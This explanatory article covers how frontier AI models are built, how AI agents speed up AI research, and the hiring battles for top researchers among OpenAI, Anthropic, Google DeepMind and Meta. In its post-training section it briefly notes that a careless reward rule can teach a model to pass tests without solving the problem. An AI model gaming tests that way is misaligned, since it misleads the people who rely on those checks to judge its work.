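# The hiring of prominent AI researchers and the use of AI to speed up AI research

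## How is a frontier AI model made, and who does the work?

Andrej Karpathy, one of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and a founding member of OpenAI, joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic in May 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* that he would help launch a team that uses Anthropic's model, Claude, to speed up the research behind later versions of Claude. AI companies compete hard for a small number of such researchers, who now hand part of their work to the models they build, so a company that hires one also gains someone to direct a large amount of work done by AI models.

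Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Seven former OpenAI employees launched Anthropic in 2021 because, they said, they wanted a company that put safety first (Vox, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for models that anyone could download. xAI, founded by Elon Musk in 2023 and now owned by SpaceX, makes the Grok models. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) described an open contest among these five, with Mistral and Cohere as national champions in Europe and Canada. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading developers in China.

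### From raw data to a finished product

A model such as Claude is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input into a prediction of what comes next. Software, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. The model makes a prediction, the software compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages that often overlap, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

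Staff and contractors first collect text, images and code, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful or private material. Researchers decide how much code to include, which languages to use, and how often to repeat the best sources.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Before the run, researchers choose the network's layout, its size and how fast its weights may change. During the run, they watch for trouble. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large runs as particularly tricky and reliant on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. For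 example, it may answer a question with a list of further questions, because such lists occur in its training text.

Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for desirable output. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Researchers write the tasks and the reward rules, and a careless rule can teach a model to pass the tests without solving the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training needs less compute than pretraining but much more labour, although model-generated data has begun to reduce the labour. The report also found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models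 reason at length before they answer, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from larger pretraining runs.

Developers test the model throughout this process, typically alternating between post-training and testing until it meets their specifications. Some tests measure skill. In SWE-bench, for example, a model is given a real codebase and bug report and has to change the code to fix the bug. Other tests check for dangerous abilities or misbehaviour. People have to invent these tests and replace them when models begin to score near the maximum.

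To prepare a model for release, engineers connect it to other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. The company then sells access to the model or publishes its weights for download, and continues to correct faults through further fine-tuning. A lab can also use a model internally before releasing it. Its own researchers are then the first users, and outsiders know little about what these internal models do.

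### Six phases of research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of AI research and development into over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which jobs a technology might change, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to show anything about AI labs. Epoch AI considered sorting its tasks by stages such as pretraining and post-training, but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear in several stages.

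An invented example shows how the phases connect. A researcher notices that much of the pretraining text, such as legal boilerplate and product listings, is so predictable that the model can learn almost nothing from it. She proposes using a small model to score every document for predictability and dropping the most predictable tenth.

Her team first has to decide whether to try this. It doesn't have enough people or chips to test every idea, and two researchers who spend a month on the filter can't spend that month on something else. The choice calls for research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names this judgement as an area where humans have the advantage for now.

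To *design* the experiment, she turns the hunch into a testable hypothesis that a model trained on the filtered text will predict unseen text better than one trained with the same compute on ordinary text. For comparison, she plans a second model trained on data with a random tenth removed, so that any difference comes from which documents are missing rather than how many. She also decides in advance how large a gain would count as success.

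Then the team must *build* the scoring program, the two datasets and the evaluation. A mistake can produce a false result, for instance if documents from the test set end up in the training data. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed earlier described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation is slow.

The team can now run the training. Epoch AI includes three kinds of work in this phase: watching training and evaluation runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping finished models available to users. On the second night a chip fails, and an engineer restarts the run from the last saved copy.

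When the team *analyses* the results, it finds that the filtered model predicts ordinary prose better but is worse at programming. Code repeats itself a great deal, so the filter removed too much of it. The researcher goes back to the design phase, exempts code from the filter and repeats the experiment. This time the model reaches the same quality with 5 percent less compute. Better methods like this one increase algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute.

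She still has to *communicate* the finding by writing it up and presenting it to the people planning the next large training run. They weigh it against dozens of other proposed changes, and their choice returns the cycle to the decide phase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of much AI research as integrating an improvement into a core model, and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

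Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It acknowledges that these ratings are quite subjective. The labs have nevertheless adopted the scheme. OpenAI sorts the output of its AI agents by the six phases, and Anthropic used the automation scale to report that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

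### Labour, compute and the use of small models

All six phases draw on two main inputs, the first of which is skilled labour. Anthropic divides this into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). The division is loose, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Seniority matters more than job title. Anthropic says that newcomers carry out tasks others have specified, more experienced employees receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. The researchers labs compete for most fiercely are in this last group.

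The other input is compute, the computing capacity that a lab uses to train models, run experiments and run finished models for customers. These uses compete, since a chip running a model for customers cannot test a new training method at the same time. How a lab divides its compute therefore reveals much about its priorities, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs make the division public. OpenAI calls compute a gating factor for progress, one that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

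Scarce compute is the main reason why researchers try most ideas on small models first. As a rule of thumb, the number of calculations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the data, needs about one ten-thousandth of the compute. For the price of a single full-scale run, a lab could test the predictability filter and several thousand other ideas at that size. Small runs also finish sooner, and they let a researcher change one thing at a time, whereas a large run combines many changes and a bad one may be hard to trace.

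A change that improves a small model may not improve a large one as much. *Karpathy zu Anthropic* (2026), from the German trade site Dr. Web, reports that in March 2026 Karpathy applied 20 improvements from a small language model to a larger one, and the larger model's training time fell by 11 percent. But in an Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude-based agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in the original test, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Researchers therefore usually repeat a promising experiment at several sizes to check whether the gain holds as the model grows. Experiments on larger models cost more, so fewer ideas are tested on them, and somebody has to choose which ones.

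### Coding agents, uplift and acceleration

Before 2025, a researcher who wanted help from AI mostly asked a chatbot for a few lines of code and pasted them into a text editor. A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code, reads the results and continues over many steps with little human input. The software around the model, called "scaffolding", makes this possible by giving it tools such as a command line, access to files and a memory. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are leading examples of coding agents. In the invented project, an agent could write the scoring program, run it, read the error message, fix the bug, start the small training runs and have a comparison ready by morning.

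Uplift is the gain in one person's productivity, or on one task, from using AI. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance raises a lab's overall pace of progress. The two can differ widely. Suppose the filter project takes ten weeks without AI, with four spent writing code, five waiting for training runs and one on discussion. An agent that makes the coding four times as fast cuts those four weeks to one. The uplift on coding is 4, but the project still takes seven weeks, so it moves only about 1.4 times as fast. The lab's overall acceleration could be lower still if more projects now wait for the same chips.

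Published figures measure different things. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this count of code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, used the eightfold rise to estimate the change in a researcher's total effective output. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled it, assuming the code was as good and concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated an output about four times what it would have been without AI. The poll measured perceived uplift, and Anthropic expects that the real figure was somewhat lower.

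METR's later study, which covered the whole of Anthropic, found that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Even this number doesn't measure research acceleration alone, because a lab can also speed up by adding chips or staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it’s hard to say exactly how much", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

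Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. It is "full" when it needs no human work. Anthropic often reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor autonomously. It says it has not reached that point. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model.

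## Who has moved between the labs?

Senior researchers change employers often, so the same few names recur throughout the history of the frontier labs. The first well-known contest to hire them took place in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had entered a neural network called AlexNet in an international image-recognition competition. Entrants could give five answers for each picture. All five of AlexNet's answers were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The three researchers had also formed a company, DNNresearch, with no product and no other staff, and Hinton invited bids for it.

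Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, then an independent startup in London, all bid. 이 reports in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, that the bidding reached $44 million. Hinton and his students then stopped it because they wanted to continue their research at Google, although they might have got more by waiting. Google completed the purchase in March 2013 without publishing the price, so $44 million is the highest reported bid rather than a confirmed price.

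In 2014 Google also bought DeepMind. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* cites press reports from the time that put the price at $650 million. Sutskever stayed at Google for about two years, then co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief scientist. After leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues started Anthropic in 2021.

### The licence-and-hire deal

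Google hired Hinton's team by buying their company. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company instead pays a startup to license its technology and hires its leaders, often with some of their staff. The startup remains a separate business with its own product and remaining employees, and it can use the fee to pay its investors.

Noam Shazeer's career includes the best-known example. He and seven others wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT, Gemini and Claude. He and Daniel De Freitas later helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Google was slow to turn it into a product, and both men left in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose users hold long conversations with invented characters. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, says Shazeer is suspected of writing an anonymous memo before he left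 that criticised Google as too bureaucratic and risk-averse.

Character.AI's valuation passed $1 billion in 2023. The following year Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, and Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team moved to Google DeepMind. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini. Because the payment covered both the technology and the people, we can't tell from it how much Google was willing to pay for Shazeer alone.

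He stayed less than two years. In June 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead its research on model architecture, including successors to the transformer he had helped invent, according to 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026). After he left, none of the eight people who wrote the 2017 paper remained at Google, according to Motley Fool's *The AI Platforms Are Real. The People Who Built Them Are Leaving* (2026).

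### Meta's campaign in 2025

In 2025 Meta spent more than any earlier bidder described here. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new superintelligence team. As in a licence-and-hire deal, the founder moved and the company stayed separate. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. The money bought shares in the company, so it is a poor measure of Wang's pay.

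Meta then approached individual researchers. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* dates the present race for talent from Wang's arrival and the "nine-figure deals" that followed, meaning packages worth at least $100 million. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally invited Jiahui Yu to join. VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta* values the package Yu was reportedly offered at up to $100 million, but how much Yu collected is unclear. Companies often pay such sums largely in shares spread over several years, and Yu announced his departure in August 2026, after 14 months.

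Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had founded in 2024. Sutskever had supported the removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and resigned after Altman's return because he disagreed with OpenAI's commercial direction. By April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, although it had released no product. Meta's bid failed, but Daniel Gross, a co-founder and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, joined Meta in June.

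The evidence for a similar bid for Thinking Machines Lab is weaker. Verdict repeats a rumour that the startup rejected an offer from Meta before Meta recruited one of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch. Tulloch did return to Meta, a former employer, in October 2025.

### Thinking Machines loses its founders

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 20 former OpenAI employees. By the middle of the year the company had no product but had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. In October, the month Tulloch left, it released its first product, Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning language models. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, a co-founder, also left in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI.

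Lilian Weng, another co-founder, followed six months later. She announced on 27 July that she was leaving because the role was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Two days later, news came out that she was returning to OpenAI to lead its research on recursive self-improvement, as 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) counts her as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

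Metz left OpenAI for Meta, which he joined in August 2026 and where he reports to Wang, according to Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had previously left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and then returned, so this was his third change of employer in about two years.

One explanation for these losses is that large companies make better offers, and Verdict argues that startups struggle to match what Meta can pay. But some founding teams break up for other reasons. At H Company, a French startup that former Google DeepMind employees founded in 2023, three of the five co-founders left after the company raised $220 million in its first funding round, citing "operational differences".

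### Anthropic's recruits and Google's losses

Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, but not directly from a competitor. After OpenAI, he led the team behind the vision software for Tesla's driver-assistance system, then founded Eureka Labs, an education startup. He wrote that he was excited to "get back to R&D". Anthropic also hired Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, and Eric Boyd, who had run Microsoft's AI platform. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists them among the company's most important recruits of the year, but both work on computing infrastructure rather than new training methods.

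Within about 48 hours of Shazeer announcing his departure from Google, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both companies confirmed the move (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Anthropic did not say what his job would be. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who were core authors on AlphaFold 3 and had also worked on Gemini, followed him to Anthropic.

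Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, were down 6 to 7 percent at one point on Monday 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement became widely known. Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) put the loss in market value at roughly $250 billion to $270 billion. Kahn, writing the next day, reported a fall of more than 5 percent.

Investors had reasons to sell besides the two researchers' departures, so these sums don't show how much the market valued the two. The shares had already come down from a record high in May. On the Sunday, the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that AI models were becoming commodities. Investors also worried about spending: Alphabet had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October, and its free cash flow in the first quarter was 47 percent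 lower than a year earlier. Nobody can separate these causes using a single day's share price, although RTTNews also put the departures first in *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh* (2026).

On 5 August, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations. The same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. His co-founders were Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all from Google. Alphabet's shares closed 4 percent lower.

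Alphabet still has a stake in these four people's work as a founding investor in Discovery Loop, and it will supply the startup with cloud computing (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean said that working outside a public company would leave the team freer to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

Others left Google to start their own companies. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, Love, Ghaffary and colleagues attribute the wave of departures to frustration with Google's competitive position and the appeal of rivals preparing to go public. They also report that although Google merged its Californian and London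 laboratories in 2023, the researchers continued to work on separate continents, which slowed decisions and annoyed people in both places.

Meta also hired from Google. Denny Zhou, known for his work on reasoning in language models, left quietly to join Meta, according to VietTimes. But Meta, one of the most aggressive recruiters, has also lost more than 200 well-known researchers, according to a count by the research platform alphaXiv cited in the same article. They include Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, who left after 12 years to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. LeCun wanted to build models that simulate the physical world, while Meta was concentrating on language models.

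### Departures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI gained people in 2026 but also steadily lost them. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led its work on reasoning models, resigned in January after nearly seven years. He told colleagues in a message that he wanted to try research that was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He was interested in continuous learning, a model's ability to take in new information over time without forgetting what it has already learned.

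The main disagreement appears to have been over compute. People close to Tworek said OpenAI had repeatedly refused his requests for more, and that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought the company's existing approach was more promising. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* reports that researchers asked senior managers for computing "credits" before starting a project. Teams outside the main language-model work often received too few to test their ideas, or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed the wider criticism and said foundational research still used most of the company's compute.

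Some of those who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should treat emotionally dependent users, moved there early in the year. Clive Chan, the second person to join OpenAI's chip project, moved in June. By that month, more than 15 former senior OpenAI employees held important positions at Anthropic, seven of them from safety teams. VietTimes also cites an estimate by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. This is probably the best available measure of the balance of movement between the two companies, though it covers engineers in general, most of whom are not prominent researchers.

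Other employees resigned over safety concerns. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, then quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

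Coxon's resignation matters particularly to Anthropic's history because of why its founders left OpenAI and because safety researchers later followed them. Dario Amodei had a different worry that summer, that new employees were joining for the pay rather than the mission.

A few appointments were brief. Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist, announced on 3 November that he was leaving OpenAI, about five months after news of his arrival. He said he wanted to explore new directions.

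### Chinese labs and the route to the United States

Chinese companies also recruit from the American labs, but there is little evidence on individual moves. On 25 November the Chinese outlet DeepTech reported that Ruochen Wang had left OpenAI and returned to China. Wang had led development of ChatGPT's voice feature and appeared in the GPT-5 launch presentation. According to 凤凰网's *华人研究员接连离职、GPT-6.2口碑失守* (2026), he may join the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan models, but there was no official confirmation.

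The best-known move of the autumn went the other way, when Nathan Chen Guangyu, a 17-year-old researcher, left Moonshot in October and said he was moving from China to the United States. He had spent less than a year at the company, where he helped develop techniques that made its Kimi models cheaper. The Korea Times' *Chinese teen AI prodigy Nathan Chen said to be joining US start-up* (2026) named Discovery Loop as his likely destination. The claim came from Arfur Grok, an anonymous social media account that tracks AI researchers. Chen did not respond to questions, and Discovery Loop would not comment.

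Anonymous accounts have become a common source of news about these moves, and their record is mixed. Fried notes that Arfur Grok has correctly identified several recent moves, including Metz's. But on the day Karpathy joined Anthropic, another post falsely announced that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had joined too, which led users to joke that Anthropic had hired Albert Einstein and various athletes.

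Returns to China still seem uncommon overall. A study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, found that one Chinese AI researcher had gone back for every 30 working in the United States. Lebanon24's *الصين وأميركا تتنافسان على عقول الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, cites the study and also mentions Chinese efforts to attract foreign researchers with grants and easier visas.

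Chinese research has grown regardless. In 2022, six of the 30 institutions with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese, and the number has since risen to 12. With so few researchers returning, the growth probably comes more from people who trained or stayed in China than from recruits from American labs.

### The flow from universities

Hinton's sale was also an early case of a company recruiting from a university. Krizhevsky and Sutskever joined Google full-time, but Hinton kept his professorship and split his time between Google and Toronto. In 2014 DeepMind hired the seven founders of two companies that had grown out of research at Oxford, and the three who were professors also kept their university posts. In 2016 Apple bought Turi, a startup that began as a project at the University of Washington, and put its founder, Professor Carlos Guestrin, in charge of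 machine learning.

Economists from the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and other institutions have since measured how common such moves are by tracking the jobs, incomes, papers and patents of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Industry employed 48 percent of them in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. Younger researchers who moved mostly joined companies with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, rather than startups.

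The pay gap between industry and universities widened over the same period. In 2015 dollars, the top 1 percent of researchers in industry earned $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while top incomes at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The best-paid people in industry went from earning about twice as much as their university counterparts to about five times as much. Researchers who left universities entirely for industry ended up earning 63 percent more, on average, than similar researchers who moved between universities.

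In 2026 the labs recruited higher-ranking academics than before, and also hired from outside computer science. Jelani Nelson, who chaired the computer science division at the University of California, Berkeley, joined Anthropic in July. Nelson is known for algorithms that summarise very large streams of data using little memory. The Stanford economist Chad Jones joined the company at the end of June, while on leave from his university, to study AI and economic growth. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also joined Anthropic that year.

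Open research suffers when such people stop publishing. In the study of 42,000 researchers, those who left universities entirely for industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year than similar colleagues who stayed, and filed 530 percent more patents. A patent discloses an invention but restricts who may use it, and it is a poor substitute for a paper that lets another group repeat an experiment.

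Part of this difference may come from the people rather than the jobs. A professor who has lost interest in writing papers may be more willing to join a company, and would have published less anyway. Comparing them with similar researchers reduces this problem but can't remove it. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the largest pay offers, so the study can't show how much the current competition has added.

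Researchers also leave universities for the resources that companies have. Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and colleagues at Stanford have argued that universities struggle to provide the combination of engineers, data and compute that frontier research requires. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Stanford's *2026 AI Index*. A professor who wants to study how such a model learns during pretraining may have to work for the company training it.

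The effect on teaching is harder to establish, since jobs, incomes, papers and patents don't show how many students a department can supervise or how well it trains them. A full departure removes a supervisor, while a joint post or a period of leave may do less harm. A returning professor can also bring back knowledge that companies no longer publish. Some companies have given money to the universities they recruited from. Google donated $600,000 to Hinton's research group shortly before announcing its purchase of his company, and DeepMind gave Oxford research funding worth millions of dollars. The 42,000-researcher study argues that universities can influence the outcome through their rules on joint appointments, intellectual property and research with companies.

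## Why do labs pay so much for a few researchers, and has it paid off?

In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, including $100 million in the first year, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). Offers to engineers were more often in the middle tens of millions. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages of up to $300 million over four years, and *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) puts a few above $1 billion. These are all reported offers, and no one is known to have received these sums.

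### Small improvements to a very large budget

A senior researcher helps decide which experiments get chips and which changes go into the next large training run. The compute for those experiments and runs can cost far more than even a very high salary.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and a researcher finds a method that gives the same results with 2 percent less. The gain is

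0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million a year.

The lab would probably use the spare chips for more training rather than save the money. A $300 million package over four years costs $75 million a year, so on these numbers a gain of 0.75 percent would cover it.

This simple version overstates what the researcher adds. If colleagues would have found the same method six months later, the hire brings a one-time gain of half a year's savings, or $100 million. The lab also has to set the pay before it knows the result. If the hire raises the chance of finding the method this year from 20 to 50 percent, the expected gain is 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million, which is less than the salary.

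Budgets larger than $10 billion have the opposite effect. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $380 billion in 2025 and projects $650 billion for 2026. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve customers, and researchers direct only part of it.

None of this explains why a lab would pay one person $75 million instead of hiring 75 people at $1 million each. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) attributes it to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the "superstar effect". Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a very large market and hiring more people of lesser ability can't replace that person. For example, American actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while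 the ratio for truck drivers is 1.4.

AI research seems to meet both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches all its users, and scarce compute makes it hard to make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. An exceptional researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

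The case for paying a star depends heavily on that last assumption. It weakens if very good researchers think differently from one another, because a group of them may well find the third insight. A lab that already has several stars may also gain little from one more.

If the theory is right, pay is a poor measure of talent. Epoch AI estimates that stars earn over $30 million a year and postdoctoral researchers around $50,000. The difference in ability could be modest, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Competition may widen the pay gap further, since a lab that expects the winner to take a market worth trillions of dollars will pay heavily for a slightly better chance of winning.

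### What else a lab gets

Researchers who have worked on large training runs know the results of experiments that their former employer paid for and never published, including which ideas failed at scale. A competitor might have to spend a lot of money to learn the same things. A confidentiality agreement can forbid researchers to take code or documents, but they will still remember which methods didn't work.

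This knowledge becomes more valuable as labs publish less. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

A well-known researcher may also attract others. Two of John Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues followed him to Anthropic, and Meta hired Andrew Tulloch and three other members of Thinking Machines' founding team. But colleagues often have the same reasons to leave, so we can't assume that they moved because of the well-known researcher.

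Hiring a researcher away from a rival also does the rival some harm. After Meta recruited several people from OpenAI, OpenAI's head of research wrote that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". In principle, a lab could pay a researcher more than their work is worth to it if the rival loses enough. It is hard to establish whether any lab has done this deliberately, because executives have little reason to admit it.

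Prominent researchers can also attract investors. Verdict explains that investors backed Thinking Machines before it had a product because of its founding team. TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic* suggested that investors could see Karpathy's move as a vote of confidence while Anthropic prepared to go public. If a hire raised the valuation of a $500 billion company by 0.1 percent, that would add $500 million, more than almost any pay package. But nobody has measured such an effect for a single hire.

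### Why researchers choose one lab over another

Labs pay partly in shares, so a researcher who changes employer is also betting on whose shares will rise. Meta and Alphabet are already listed and very large, so their shares are unlikely to rise tenfold. In June 2026 Newcomer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for stock market listings in the autumn. A listing can multiply the value of early shares and makes them much easier to sell.

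Three current and two former Google DeepMind employees told Nolan that such shares were one reason for the recent departures. They also mentioned cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

Compute also matters to researchers, as Jerry Tworek's dispute with OpenAI showed. But a company's total supply is a poor predictor of how much one researcher will get, and Google has lost people despite having plenty of compute.

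Researchers now use their employer's unreleased models in their own work, which gives them a reason to prefer the lab with the best models. There is little direct evidence on how much this affects where they choose to work. According to figures that Nolan published from Zeki Data, a British data company, 25 percent of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Few people thought Meta had better models than OpenAI at the time, so Meta's larger share suggests that money can outweigh model quality.

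Some researchers care most about the kind of work they do. DeepMind had long attracted people who wanted to do open-ended science, and a former engineer told Nolan that those who joined before 2023 "suddenly" had to build products for Google. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind lost researchers around the time it tightened its publication rules. The rules may have contributed to the departures, but Meta was making its offers at about the same time.

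Anthropic is the usual example of a lab that keeps people through its mission. According to OODA Loop, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented employees Meta hadn't approached. Most stayed anyway. They may well have believed in the company's aims, but they also held shares that were rising quickly in value, so it is hard to separate the two motives.

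### Who keeps their people?

Two sets of figures allow a comparison between labs. SignalFire counted how many of the people each lab hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki compared arrivals with departures among 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies.

| Lab | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) |
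|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads in both columns, but DeepMind falls from a close second place to last. This is partly because most of the SignalFire period came before Meta's campaign, and in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind was still hiring about 12 people for each one who left.

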